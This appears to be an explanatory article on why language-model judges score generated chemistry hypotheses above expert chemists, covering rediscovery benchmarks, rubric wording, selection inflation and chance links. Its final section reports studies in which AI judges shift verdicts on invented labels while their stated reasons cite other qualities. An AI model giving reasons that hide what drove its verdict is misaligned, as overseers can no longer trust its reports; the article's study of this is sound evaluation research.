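# Why language-model judges score generated scientific hypotheses higher than experts do: leniency or real relatedness

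## Scoring a generated hypothesis against a published one

A common way to evaluate scientific hypotheses generated by a language model is a rediscovery test. The tester chooses a paper published after the model's training data ends and gives the model only the paper's research question, usually with a short survey of earlier methods. The model proposes hypotheses, and each is scored on how close it comes to the one in the paper. Since the model cannot have read the paper, a close match suggests that it reached the hypothesis from older knowledge.

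A second language model, the judge, usually scores the generated hypothesis by comparing it with the published one. Chemists tend to score the same hypotheses lower than the judge does. Either the judge scores too leniently or its higher scores reflect real similarities that the chemists overlooked. Which explanation is right matters because developers now report such scores as evidence that their systems can do science.

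### The rediscovery test

Much of this work descends from *MOOSE-Chem* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a chemistry study that built a system of the same name to search the literature for useful ideas and combine them into hypotheses. The study tested the system on TOMATO-Chem, a benchmark of 51 papers in chemistry and materials science, 27 of them from *Nature* or *Science* and 20 from *Nature*'s sister journals. All 51 first appeared online in 2024, after the October 2023 end of the training data for GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that ran the system. An earlier social-science study by the same lead author, *Large Language Models for Automated Open-domain Scientific Hypotheses Discovery* (2023), similarly paired a model whose training data ended in September 2021 with papers from after January 2023, but its raters scored qualities such as novelty and helpfulness.

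Chemistry PhD students broke each TOMATO-Chem paper down by hand into its background, its hypothesis, and its "inspirations", the pieces of outside knowledge (typically one to three) that the paper applied to the problem. They then checked that the background survey didn't reveal the hypothesis. For example, if a paper proposed replacing barium chloride with barium sulfate, the survey could mention the chloride but not the sulfate.

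One of the papers, from *Nature*, is about attaching deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, to ring-shaped carbon compounds. Its hypothesis is that a nitrogen-doped ruthenium electrode will do this efficiently, with heavy water supplying the deuterium. In Yang and colleagues' simplified account, the background includes only the fact that the best existing methods use electricity, and the inspirations are ruthenium, nitrogen doping and heavy water. In one experiment the system received the right inspiration papers and only had to combine them, while in a harder one it had to find them in a collection of 300.

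Yang and colleagues doubt that a chemist can reliably say whether a new hypothesis is good. They argue that even a slight change of topic leaves a chemist unable to give a reliable opinion, and that a specialist in the right area may still struggle with an untested idea. Laboratory work would settle the matter, but Babaei, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAIL* that nobody can run experiments for a whole benchmark's worth of hypotheses. Reviewers have already read a published paper and experiments support it, so the assessor only has to say how much of it the new hypothesis recovers. That is easier to judge, but it is not quite the same as whether the new hypothesis is good.

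One MOOSE-Chem run over the 51 papers produced 7,659 hypotheses, about 150 per paper, and an expert who spent ten minutes comparing each with the published hypothesis would need more than 1,200 hours. A simple program that counts shared words is fast enough, but it misses paraphrases. In an ecology example from *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026), a claim that migrating insects move north in spring should match a finding that monarch butterflies turn up at higher latitudes between March and August, though the two sentences share hardly any words. Researchers therefore use language models as judges because they are cheap to run and can cope with paraphrase.

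### The matched score

Yang and colleagues devised the matched score, which runs from 0 to 5. It counts key points, which are the main methodological ideas that the annotators listed for the reference. The judge receives the generated hypothesis, the reference and the list of key points.

| Matched score | What the generated hypothesis does |
|---|---|
| 5 | Covers three key points, or all of them, and uses them much as the reference does; anything it adds is free of apparent flaws |
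| 4 | Covers the same amount in the same way, but adds something with an apparent flaw |
| 3 | Covers two key points and uses them similarly, with others still missing |
| 2 | Covers one key point and uses it similarly, with others still missing |
| 1 | Covers at least one key point, but uses it differently |
| 0 | Covers no key point |

In this example, the deuterium paper's three inspirations are its key points. A hypothetical proposal that drives the reaction with a ruthenium compound as a light-absorbing dye, and gets its deuterium from a labelled alcohol, would score 1 because it uses ruthenium but not as an electrode. A proposal for a plain ruthenium electrode in heavy water would score 3 because it has two key points in their original roles. Doping that electrode with nitrogen would raise the score to 5. If the proposal also called for topping up the cell with ordinary water halfway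 through, which would dilute the deuterium, a judge that noticed the mistake should lower the score to 4.

The steps on this scale are uneven. Most depend on counting key points, but the step from 4 to 5 depends on whether the judge knows enough chemistry to see a flaw. When a reference has only one key point, a hypothesis that covers it and uses it similarly scores 4 or 5, and scores of 2 and 3 never occur. A 4 can therefore mean that the hypothesis recovered three key points or only one. Yang and colleagues regard even a 3 as very high, since it normally means the system has recovered two main innovations of a paper in a leading journal.

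Yang and colleagues make clear that a low matched score does not make a hypothesis bad. The score measures similarity to one published hypothesis, so a proposal that scores 0 might still work, and only laboratory testing can show whether it does. In one experiment, they turned off the feedback the system normally gets during generation on how significant its hypotheses are. Matched scores rose, and the number of papers whose hypotheses averaged in the top two score bands increased from 23 to 36 out of 51. They interpret this as a sign that pushing for significance moves the model's hypotheses further from existing work, and so further from the published one, possibly towards something better.

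### Later versions of the test

*ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method well beyond those 51 papers, to 1,386 papers from 2024 in twelve disciplines, including law and mathematics. It kept the 0-to-5 levels but tightened the wording, so that a hypothesis has to use a key point "nearly identically" to earn full credit for it. When given the right inspirations, the best model, Qwen Plus, averaged 57% of the maximum, or just under 2.9 points. Some of the tested models had training data from as late as mid-2024, so they may have been trained on a few of the papers. There is no obvious sign that this helped, since Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the latest stated cutoff, came last at composing hypotheses.

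In August 2026 Babaei and colleagues reused TOMATO-Chem and added 50 newer papers. Their prompt for scoring key points keeps the original six-point scale almost word for word, and they again used GPT-4o as the judge, though it was by then more than two years old. Their system averaged 2.38 on that scale, compared with 2.14 for MOOSE-Chem. An organic chemist rated the hypotheses for plausibility, novelty and other qualities, but nobody checked by hand the scores for how well they matched the reference.

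Other recent tests keep the reference and change the scale. *MOOSE-Star* (Yang and Bing, 2026) has GPT-4o estimate how much of the reference's content a hypothesis recovers, with up to four points each for motivation, mechanism and method. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) splits a paper's main finding into smaller discoveries for scoring. *Reconstruction* (Chen, Fei and colleagues, 2026) uses a yes-or-no verdict and covers 643 papers, 236 of which became public after every tested model's training cutoff. Between 3% and 15% of each frontier model's hypotheses matched the reference, depending on the model and the field. Chen and colleagues say they have not yet measured how often people agree with those verdicts.

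### What a higher score from the judge could mean

In the chemistry study, the judge usually scored hypotheses one to two points higher than the experts did. "Overrating" here means scoring above the experts, whatever the cause and whoever is right.

A gap like this should be separated into bias and random error. The judge's bias relative to the experts is the average, across all hypotheses, of the judge's score minus the expert's, and it persists however many hypotheses are added. Random error is the scatter around that average, and it cancels out over a large sample. Chen and colleagues found a bias among their own judges, with Claude and GPT models systematically more permissive than Kimi and GLM, two Chinese models. A worked example from Babaei and colleagues may be a case of random error. The reference combined a continuous-flow reactor with automatic optimisation. The system's first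 draft already proposed a continuous-flow reactor, yet it scored 0 for key points. If continuous flow was on the list of key points, the judge's score was too low.

Two raters can also have high agreement but low correlation, or the reverse. Agreement means that they give the same score, and correlation means that their scores rise and fall together. Suppose experts give four hypotheses 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is perfect, but the two never agree. Now suppose the experts score nine out of ten hypotheses at 2 and one at 3, and the judge does the same but picks a different hypothesis for the 3. They agree on eight out of ten, but the correlation is slightly negative.

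Whether agreement or correlation matters depends on the claim. Claiming that a system recovers two key points of a *Nature* paper requires agreement, while correlation may be enough to claim that one system beats another, provided the judge overrates both equally. It may not. Yang and colleagues had several models score the same hypotheses from MOOSE-Chem and from an older system, SciMON. Using the best score per paper, GPT-4o put MOOSE-Chem ahead by about 1.5 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet put it ahead by about 0.6. The margins differed mostly because Claude gave SciMON much higher scores than GPT-4o did.

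As for why a judge would score above the experts, there are four candidate explanations, and several may be true at once.

Leniency is a tendency to give content more credit than the stated rubric warrants. A judge would be lenient if it gave the ruthenium dye a 3 because ruthenium and deuterium both appear in it. In that case, the experts' lower score would be accurate.

The experts could be the ones who are wrong. Relatedness is how much of the reference's specific content a hypothesis shares, and a hypothesis can share a key point without naming it. For example, a proposal to heat an electrode's carbon support in ammonia is a proposal for nitrogen doping, because the treatment adds nitrogen to the carbon. A chemist from another speciality, or one in a hurry, might miss this, but a model trained on a broad literature would recognize it.

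A third possible explanation is a construct difference, in which two raters measure different things, such as shared content and practical usefulness, and neither is mistaken. The judge may count key points while the chemist, using the same rubric, marks down a proposal too muddled to act on. Even a single judge's scores can differ considerably depending on what it measures. In Babaei and colleagues' test, GPT-4o gave the same set of hypotheses an average of 3.69 for matching the reference's main idea, on a scale of 1 to 5, and 2.38 for covering its key points.

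Finally, the gap may come partly from which hypotheses the experts saw. If a hundred hypotheses all deserve a 2, an unbiased judge might score eighty of them correctly but, by chance, give ten a 4 and ten a 0. Its average would be correct, but experts who saw only the two highest-scored hypotheses would find two 4s that should have been 2s. This selection effect arises because the outputs that a noisy judge scores highest are mostly ones it has scored too high. Yang and colleagues had experts score the two or four hypotheses that GPT-4o had scored highest for each paper, so selection very probably accounts for some of the gap they found.

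## The gap between judge and experts in the chemistry study

Two chemistry PhD students scored some of the MOOSE-Chem hypotheses on the same 0-to-5 scale as GPT-4o. They saw only GPT-4o's top two hypotheses for each paper in the easier experiment, where the system received the right inspirations, and GPT-4o's top four in the harder one, where the system had to find them.

### How often the scores agreed

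Yang and colleagues compared 392 pairs of scores, one from GPT-4o and one from an expert in each pair. They counted how many pairs had identical scores and how many had scores less than two points apart, which for whole-number scores means at most one point. To see how much chemists agree with each other, they had a third chemist check 48 randomly chosen expert scores.

| Pairs | Identical | Less than two points apart | Two or more points apart |
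|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and an expert (392) | 34.5% | 54.2% | 45.8% |
| Two experts (48) | 43.8% | 85.4% | 14.6% |

The chemists gave identical scores less than half the time. With 48 pairs, their true rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 58%, and GPT-4o's 34.5% rate of exact agreement with an expert falls inside that range. The difference is clearer for large gaps. Two chemists were at least two points apart in about one pair in seven, while GPT-4o and an expert were that far apart in almost half. Yang and colleagues write that GPT-4o usually scored one to two points higher, but gaps of two points or more make up about 70% of its disagreements with experts.

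The chemistry study calls the consistency between GPT-4o and the experts "medium to high", but by a rough comparison it is hardly better than chance. If GPT-4o's best score for each paper in the easier experiment were paired at random with the experts' best scores, about 27% of the pairs would be identical and 57% would be less than two points apart. The actual figures are 34.5% and 54.2%. Randomly pairing two lists of expert scores in the same way gives 29% and 68%, and the chemists agreed with each other clearly more than that. The comparison is rough because the 392 pairs include more than the best scores from one experiment. It is also a hard test for GPT-4o, because the experts saw only the hypotheses it scored highest, which left little variation in its scores for theirs to match.

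The figures for the chemists may overstate how often two chemists working separately would agree. The third chemist was checking existing scores, and someone who can see a colleague's score is more likely to give the same one.

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues offer an explanation for the gap. They write that GPT-4o "can usually find a way to explain" a link between a generated hypothesis and the main innovations of the published one. They add that its explanation "usually is not wrong", but that experts may find the hypothesis too unclear to convey the new idea to a scientist who wants to use it.

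If the links GPT-4o finds are correct, the overlap is real and its score is partly justified. If the experts took marks off for lack of clarity, they were measuring something the matched score doesn't cover, since its levels depend on key points and flaws. Both may be true, but the study doesn't count how often the links were correct or how often an expert marked a hypothesis down for being unclear. Its explanation is a reasonable impression from people who had seen the scores. The explanation also omits that GPT-4o's own scores decided which hypotheses the experts saw.

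Scores can depend heavily on how much credit loose matches get. In *MOOSE-Chem2* (2025), a follow-up that searches for more detailed hypotheses, a language model scores how well a generated hypothesis matches each component of the published one, from 0 (absent) to 3 (an exact match). The best search method recovered 40.4% of the components when any link counted, but got 23.0% of the available points.

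### Average scores

Agreement percentages don't show how far apart the scores were on average. The table below gives the number of papers, out of 51, whose best hypothesis reached each score. The means follow from these counts. For the experts, "best" means the best of the two or four hypotheses they saw.

| Rater and experiment | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, easier | 28 | 1 | 19 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4.06 |
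| Experts, easier | 9 | 12 | 22 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 3.39 |
| Experts, harder | 0 | 2 | 19 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 2.06 |

For the harder experiment, Yang and colleagues report GPT-4o's mean best score, 4.02, but not the counts. GPT-4o scored the system almost as high when it had to find the inspirations as when it received them, whereas the experts' scores fell by 1.3 points. In the harder experiment, the experts gave no hypothesis a 5, and for six papers they gave a 0 to all four of the hypotheses GPT-4o had scored highest. The gap between GPT-4o and the experts was 0.67 points in the easier experiment and 1.96 in the harder one.

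In the easier experiment, GPT-4o's best scores were nearly all 5s and 3s. This helps explain why large disagreements were so common, since a judge that rarely gives a 4 will often be two points away from an expert who gives a 3. On this scale, only an apparent flaw separates a 4 from a 5. GPT-4o gave 28 papers a 5 and only one a 4, so it hardly ever found a flaw, while the experts found flaws in the hypotheses for 12 of the 21 papers where they saw full coverage. If the experts had found flaws as rarely as GPT-4o did, their mean would have risen from 3.39 to about 3.6, closing a third of the gap. The rest comes from how many key points each rater thought the hypothesis covered.

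### Other judges

Yang and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro score the hypotheses with the same instructions. All three judges date from 2024 and newer models have long since replaced them, so these results show how judges behaved at the time. The results are still relevant to recent work because Babaei and colleagues gave a language model nearly the same scoring instructions in August 2026.

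In the easier experiment, all three model judges scored above the experts, so the gap isn't specific to GPT-4o. The mean best score was 4.41 with Claude, 4.06 with GPT-4o and 3.86 with Gemini, compared with 3.39 for the experts. Gemini was the strictest of the three models, with a best score of 5 for 20 papers and 4 for 18.

The harder experiment compares MOOSE-Chem with three older systems. MOOSE is an earlier system for social science by the same lead author, SciMON was built for language technology and biochemistry, and a system by Qi and colleagues for biomedicine. Each cell below gives the mean best score per paper, then the mean over all scored hypotheses.

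| System | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOOSE-Chem | 4.02 / 2.56 | 4.47 / 3.70 | 3.69 / 2.44 |
| MOOSE | 2.88 / 2.46 | 3.90 / 3.56 | 3.04 / 2.69 |
| SciMON | 2.55 / 2.28 | 3.82 / 3.53 | 2.98 / 2.62 |
| Qi and colleagues' system | 2.69 / 2.36 | 3.43 / 3.09 | 2.22 / 1.85 |

On best scores, every judge puts MOOSE-Chem first and MOOSE second. The order of the bottom two systems depends on the judge, with SciMON last under GPT-4o and third under Gemini and Claude. MOOSE-Chem leads MOOSE by 1.14 points with GPT-4o, 0.65 with Gemini and 0.57 with Claude.

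MOOSE-Chem's lead is much less secure on average scores. It is ahead of MOOSE by only 0.10 points with GPT-4o and 0.14 with Claude, and it ranks third with Gemini. Yang and colleagues attribute its modest average to a step that forces the system to try varied ideas, many of which make little sense. If they are right, its strength is in its best hypotheses, whose scores are also the most likely to be too high by chance. The study reports no expert scores for the older systems, so it doesn't show whether chemists would rank the four systems in the same order.

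Smaller findings depend even more on which model is the judge. Yang and colleagues conclude that giving the system a survey of earlier methods helps it. In the easier experiment, the survey raised the mean best score from 3.92 to 4.06 with GPT-4o as judge, lowered it from 4.59 to 4.41 with Claude, and barely changed it with Gemini.

### How selection inflates a score

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the selection effect for decisions in general. People who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than they estimated, even if no estimate is biased. The expected shortfall grows with the number of options. If a judge scores equally good candidates with some random error, the top scorer of four will look better than it is by about one standard deviation of that error, and the top scorer of sixteen by about 1.8, according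 to figures in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026).

The size of the effect depends on the judge's reliability, the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between the hypotheses. A reliability of 1 means that the scores contain no noise, and 0 means that they contain nothing else. The formula is:

inflation = (1 − reliability) × (mean of the selected scores − mean of all scores)

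In the earlier example, all hundred hypotheses deserve a 2, so there are no real differences to detect and reliability is 0. The two selected hypotheses scored 4 and the overall mean was 2, so the formula correctly gives an inflation of 2 points.

When the experts' scores are the standard, "real differences" means differences that the experts would also see. A judge that consistently rewards something the experts don't value could have low reliability in this sense even if it gives a hypothesis the same score every time, so running it again would not reveal the problem.

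Trochim, in *Regression to the Mean*, puts the same rule in terms of two tests. If scores are about equally spread out on both, a group chosen for its extreme scores on one test will move back towards the average on the other, by a share of its distance from the average equal to one minus the correlation. In one of Trochim's examples, the population averages 50 on the first test, the chosen group averages 30, and the correlation is 0.5. The group should average 40 on the second test even though nothing about it has changed. If everyone also gains 15 points between the tests, the group should average 55. Of its 25-point rise, 15 points are real gain and 10 come from how the group was chosen.

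Like those 15 points, a judge's bias shifts every score by the same amount, whichever hypotheses someone selects. The selection effect adds to that shift. Hu and Tang's formula has the same two parts, with one term for selection and another for any error that all the candidates share.

They also tested the formula on real data from language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. They chose the best of four rewrites by its results on a small set of questions, then measured it again on other questions. When they chose using 16 questions, the winner kept between 1% and 51% of its apparent advantage over the average rewrite. The formula's predictions of the share kept were off by about six percentage points on average.

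The inflation can be much smaller when each score rests on more evidence. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) studies the same effect in public rankings of language models, where the top model owes its place partly to luck. In one estimate, a leading score is inflated by 0.9 percentage points. Each score in such a ranking averages a model's results over a set of tasks, whereas a matched score is the judge's rating of a single hypothesis, so chance errors don't average out.

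In the harder chemistry experiment, GPT-4o's best scores averaged 4.02, which was 1.46 points higher than the 2.56 average of all its scores. If the reliability of its scoring were 0.5, selection would inflate the best scores by 0.73 points. Without that inflation, they would average about 3.3.

The study doesn't report how reliably GPT-4o scores hypotheses for the same paper relative to one another, which matters when a judge picks the best of several hypotheses on the same question. That reliability may well be low. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5, a 2025 model, score four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation came from prompts on which all the answers were good or all were poor.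 GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. It also gave so many identical scores that the top answer was nearly always tied with another.

The value of 0.27 is only a guide to how low the figure might be, because GPT-5 was judging chatbot answers rather than chemistry hypotheses and had no published answer for comparison. The table below splits the 1.96-point gap in the harder experiment into selection and bias at several levels of reliability.

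| Reliability | Inflation from selection | Left over as bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.96 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.23 |
| 0.27 | 1.06 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1.46 | 0.50 |

### What selection cannot explain

Even in the last row of that table, half a point of the gap remains. If GPT-4o couldn't tell good hypotheses from bad ones within a paper, its top four would be no better or worse than a random four, and the experts' average score for them should match what they would give the whole pool. If GPT-4o were also unbiased, that average would be 2.56. Any real ability to pick out good hypotheses would raise it.

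The experts' best scores averaged only 2.06, so GPT-4o must have scored the pool at least half a point higher, on average, than the experts would have. This calculation uses the study's published tables, but Yang and colleagues don't make it.

It assumes that 2.56 is the average for the pool from which GPT-4o's top four came, which is very likely. In the run that produced 7,659 hypotheses, 6,451 had no matched score, only a marker showing that they had used none of the right inspirations. The other 1,208 averaged 2.72. Counting the unscored hypotheses as zeros would have lowered the average to 0.43, so 2.56 can only be an average of scored hypotheses.

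The calculation also assumes, more doubtfully, that the experts would rate GPT-4o's top-scoring hypotheses at least as highly as the rest of the pool. GPT-4o might, for instance, give its highest scores to proposals that mention many techniques, and chemists might find those the hardest to follow. The experts would then rate its top-scoring hypotheses below average, and the calculation would overstate the bias. Landesberg's 0.27 is low but positive, which suggests that judges usually rank a little better than chance. If GPT-4o did rank the hypotheses backwards, that would be a different kind of fault, and random noise wouldn't explain it either.

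The half-point gap is also subject to sampling error, because the benchmark has only 51 papers. The experts' mean of 2.06 has a standard error of about 0.15. GPT-4o's mean of 2.56 has a standard error of about 0.14, if its averages varied from paper to paper about as much as they did in the easier experiment. Treating the two means as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the gap of about 0.1 to 0.9, which is wide but excludes zero.

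The true bias is probably larger than half a point, because 2.06 is the average of the experts' highest score among the four hypotheses for each paper. Their average across all four must be lower unless they gave all four the same score. If their scores typically varied by half a point around a paper's average, the highest would be about half a point above it, and the minimum bias would be close to a full point.

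The same reasoning gives a minimum bias for the other two judges, since they scored the same pool. Claude's average of 3.70 means a bias of at least 1.6 points. Gemini's average of 2.44 means a bias of at least 0.4, which is small enough to be sampling error. Claude and GPT-4o differ by more than a point on identical hypotheses, so they can't both be close to the experts' standard.

"Bias" here still means bias relative to two chemists, both PhD students. A lenient judge would produce this result, but so could students who were unusually strict or who marked down proposals that were hard to follow. Having the experts score a random sample of the pool would have removed the selection effect and made the bias easy to measure, but it would not have identified the cause.

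The same calculation shows no bias in the easier experiment. GPT-4o's scores averaged about 2.7 over all hypotheses, while the experts' best scores averaged 3.39. With a reliability of about 0.5, selection alone could account for the whole 0.67-point gap between judge and experts. Some bias could still be present, because 3.39 is again an average of best scores, this time the better of two.

The best scores stood about equally far above the average in both experiments, by 1.3 points in the easier one and 1.46 in the harder one. If GPT-4o had been equally reliable in both, selecting the best scores would have added nearly the same amount to the gap each time. But the gap grew from 0.67 points to 1.96, so GPT-4o must have become less reliable, more biased or both when the system had to find its own inspirations. One possible reason is that the system had the right inspirations in the easier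 experiment, so much of the credit GPT-4o gave for them was deserved. In the harder one, the system often had to use similar inspirations instead, and GPT-4o may have given credit for the resemblance. An adjustment that matches GPT-4o's scores to the experts' in one experiment would therefore be wrong for the other.

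## How a language model comes to see a match

To give a matched score, a judge has to read the list of key points, look for a counterpart to each one in the generated hypothesis, decide whether the hypothesis uses it as the reference does, and turn the result into a number. The judge can give undeserved credit at any of these steps, though a model may not actually go through them. Yang and colleagues end their prompt by asking GPT-4o to evaluate the hypothesis and give a score, but they don't ask it to show its working, so it could have written out a comparison or gone straight to a number.

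### What the judge's instructions allow

The first step depends on how broadly each key point in the list is worded. In Yang and colleagues' breakdown of the deuterium paper, one inspiration is "Ruthenium as catalyst". The earlier example, a proposal with a light-absorbing ruthenium dye, scored 1 because the paper uses ruthenium as an electrode. But a dye that drives a reaction with light is also a catalyst, so a judge working from the short wording could reasonably call the use similar and give a 2. If the list also described heavy water only as a source of deuterium, the labelled alcohol would match too, and the proposal would score 3.

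Yang and colleagues tell the judge that a hypothesis may include a key point implicitly, so the judge can find a counterpart even when the hypothesis doesn't name the key point. This rule is sensible, since without it the judge would have to ignore an ammonia treatment that adds nitrogen to an electrode. But it also lets the judge decide what a text implies. Chemists often dope carbon supports with nitrogen, for example, so a judge could read nitrogen doping into a proposal that mentions only a carbon support.

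Under the prompt, a key point counts as used similarly if the same or a "very related" concept appears "in a similar way with a similar goal". The goal hardly matters in practice, because every generated hypothesis answers the same research question as the reference. The judge must then decide what "a similar way" means, and Yang and colleagues tell it only that the two hypotheses needn't be exactly the same.

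One of MOOSE-Chem's proposals for the deuterium paper was to embed ruthenium nanoparticles in nitrogen-doped graphene, a form of carbon. In the published hypothesis, the ruthenium electrode itself is nitrogen-doped. The chemist who scored the proposal counted the ruthenium and the heavy water as matches, but not the doping, and gave it a 3. A judge that rated doped graphene "very related" to doped ruthenium could have given the same text a 4 or a 5.

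At the scoring step, extra material lowers the score only if the judge notices a flaw in it. Yang and colleagues tell the judge to look for flaws using its own knowledge and not to go by the number of extras. But their prompt is stricter than their published scale in one respect. On the published scale, a hypothesis with three key points and no flaws gets a 5 even if the reference has a fourth. The prompt reserves 5 for hypotheses that cover every key point, so the same hypothesis would get a 3. For references with four or more key points, a judge that followed the prompt exactly could therefore give a lower score than an expert who followed the scale.

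Errors can also arise when the judge chooses a score. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges' scores shift when experimenters reorder the levels of a rubric, relabel them or change the reference answer. It recommends listing the levels from highest to lowest and including an answer that deserves full marks, both of which the chemistry prompt already does.

The judge's instructions allow points for a "very related" concept, so much of the credit described here isn't leniency in the sense defined earlier. The published scale contains neither that phrase nor the rule about implicit key points, and it is unclear from the study whether the chemists saw them. If the chemists worked from the scale alone, part of the gap exists because they and the judge had different instructions.

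The wording of a prompt can have a large effect on a judge's decisions. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had judges assess the same computer programs under a strict instruction and a lenient one. The Llama and Mistral judges rejected too many programs under the strict instruction and accepted too many under the lenient one, though they had no reference to compare with. When Yang and colleagues have GPT-4o rate hypotheses for quality, their prompt tells it to act as a "diligent and harsh reviewer", but their prompt for the matched score has no such line.

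### How often links arise by chance

Even if a hypothesis has nothing to do with the reference, a judge may find a link between them, and the chance of this grows with the number of things to compare. Suppose a hypothesis contains 10 elements, such as materials, techniques and conditions, and the reference has 3 key points. That makes 30 pairs. If there is a 5% chance of a plausible link in any one pair, the chance of at least one link is:

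1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 0.79

The 5% is an illustrative assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At 1%, the chance of at least one link would be 26%.

If the judge classifies the hypothesis as using the key points differently, the matched score is 1 however many links there are. If it classifies every link as similar use and finds no flaws, the score rises from 2 for one linked key point to 5 for all three. The table gives the average score for an unrelated hypothesis in each case, still assuming three key points and a 5% chance per pair.

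| Elements in the hypothesis | Chance of at least one link | Average score if every link counts as different use | Average score if every link counts as similar use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54% | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 79% | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 95% | 1.0 | 3.1 |

With 20 elements, a judge that accepted every link would average 3.1. A judge that found as many links but never accepted the use as similar would average 1.0, so deciding whether the use is similar affects the average more than finding the link does.

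The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, but real links probably cluster. A vague element such as "advanced ion engineering" could match several key points, while a precise one might match none. If links cluster in some hypotheses and the average number of links stays the same, more hypotheses will have none, and the 79% is too high. If all 30 links occurred together or not at all, the figure would fall to 5%. However, the generated hypothesis and the reference address the same research question, so their elements come from the same area of chemistry and the chance of a link per pair could well be above 5%.

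Long, crowded hypotheses give a judge the most opportunities to find links, and MOOSE-Chem's method can produce them. It revises each draft in response to feedback, including feedback on clarity, and then combines the strengths of several versions. Yang and colleagues suggest that this can leave a generated hypothesis with more detail than the published one. They offer this as one possible reason why published hypotheses ranked, on average, about 65% of the way down the list when GPT-4o rated them together with generated ones for quality.

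The matched scores show no clear sign that crowding raises them. Yang and colleagues compared the full system, which adds inspirations over several rounds, with a version that doesn't. The extra rounds should make hypotheses more crowded, but with them the average score fell from 2.73 to 2.56 with GPT-4o as judge and from 2.53 to 2.44 with Gemini. With Claude it rose slightly, from 3.59 to 3.70. This isn't a clean test, because later rounds may also have added poor ideas that took a hypothesis further from the reference.

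### When a true link is weak evidence

A link can be correct and still be poor evidence that a hypothesis has recovered a key point. What matters is its specificity, meaning how rarely the same link would fit hypotheses that lack the key point. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds after finding the link = odds before × (how often the link fits hypotheses with the key point ÷ how often it fits those without it)

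Suppose one hypothesis in ten really contains a certain key point, and a judge can make a particular link for 90% of those that do. If it can also make the link for 60% of those that don't, finding the link raises the probability that a hypothesis contains the point from 10% to only 14%. If it can make the link for just 3% of those that don't, the probability rises to 77%. The judge's explanation of the link could be equally true in both cases.

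One of Yang and colleagues' case studies contains both kinds of link. The reference is about a thermogalvanic hydrogel, a water-rich polymer that turns a temperature difference into electricity. The researchers add guanidine sulfate, a salt, to a gel of poly(vinyl alcohol) and freeze the gel in one direction to form aligned channels. They expect the result to be strong, flexible and more efficient than earlier devices.

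MOOSE-Chem also proposed a poly(vinyl alcohol) gel. Its hypothesis included freeze-casting, a salting-out step and ion interactions guided by the Hofmeister series, which ranks ions by how strongly they drive proteins and other large molecules out of solution. The hypothesis used magnesium and lithium ions, and added bioinformatics, molecular dynamics simulations, nanoindentation and electron microscopy.

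The chemist gave this hypothesis a 4. They counted freeze-casting as a match for directional freezing, and the Hofmeister series as a match for guanidine sulfate because sulfate is an important member of the series. They also called the choice of magnesium and lithium problematic.

The freezing link is fairly specific, because freeze-casting is closely related to directional freezing and most ways of making a gel involve neither. The Hofmeister link is true but much less specific. The series covers most common ions, so the same link would probably fit almost any gel with an added salt. The link also accounts for the sulfate but not the guanidine, and the hypothesis names two different ions. However, sulfate is one of the strongest salting-out ions and the hypothesis includes a salting-out step, which supports the link.

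The Hofmeister link may have added two points to the score. If the key points were guanidine sulfate and directional freezing, the chemist's reading covers both, and the poor choice of ions keeps the score at 4. Without the link, only the freezing would match, and the score would be 2.

In this case a human expert made the generous link, so chemists can also relate two loosely similar hypotheses. GPT-4o may simply accept loose links more often. A single published case can't show how often either accepts them.

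### Whether the stated reasons drive the verdict

Even a correct explanation may not show why the judge gave its score. Researchers test whether a judge's stated reasons are its real ones by changing something the judge should ignore, then checking whether the verdict changes and whether the change appears in the stated reasons.

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash pick the better text in each of 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of short stories. They gave each text an invented label stating its date or type of author, then swapped the labels and asked again. GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 72% of the time when that answer was labeled 2025 and the other 1950, but 42% after the swap. With the labels "expert" and "unknown source", the figures were 62% and 44%. Both models explained their choices by citing qualities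 such as clarity and completeness, and never mentioned the labels.

Some of the other shifts were only 3 to 7 points, which could be chance with 100 pairs, but a 30-point shift is too large for that. A judge might fairly prefer a recent answer to a factual question, but it should then have given the date as a reason. The required format also put the verdict before the reason, and GPT-4o writes its output in order, so the reason couldn't have influenced the verdict.

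In the chemistry study, Yang and colleagues' prompt describes every hypothesis as a PhD student's. In the label experiment, GPT-4o chose the first story 78% of the time when it was labeled human-written and the other machine-written, and 62% of the time when the labels were reversed. Attributing the hypotheses to a student might therefore have raised their matched scores, but the result may not apply here because GPT-4o was choosing between two texts, not scoring one against a reference.

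Judges whose reasons mention a label can still be influenced by it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with six judges and more kinds of label. On the factual questions, the dates appeared in 46% of Gemma 3 27B's reasons and 57% of Qwen3 235B's. Swapping the dates still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points, compared with 30 for GPT-4o.

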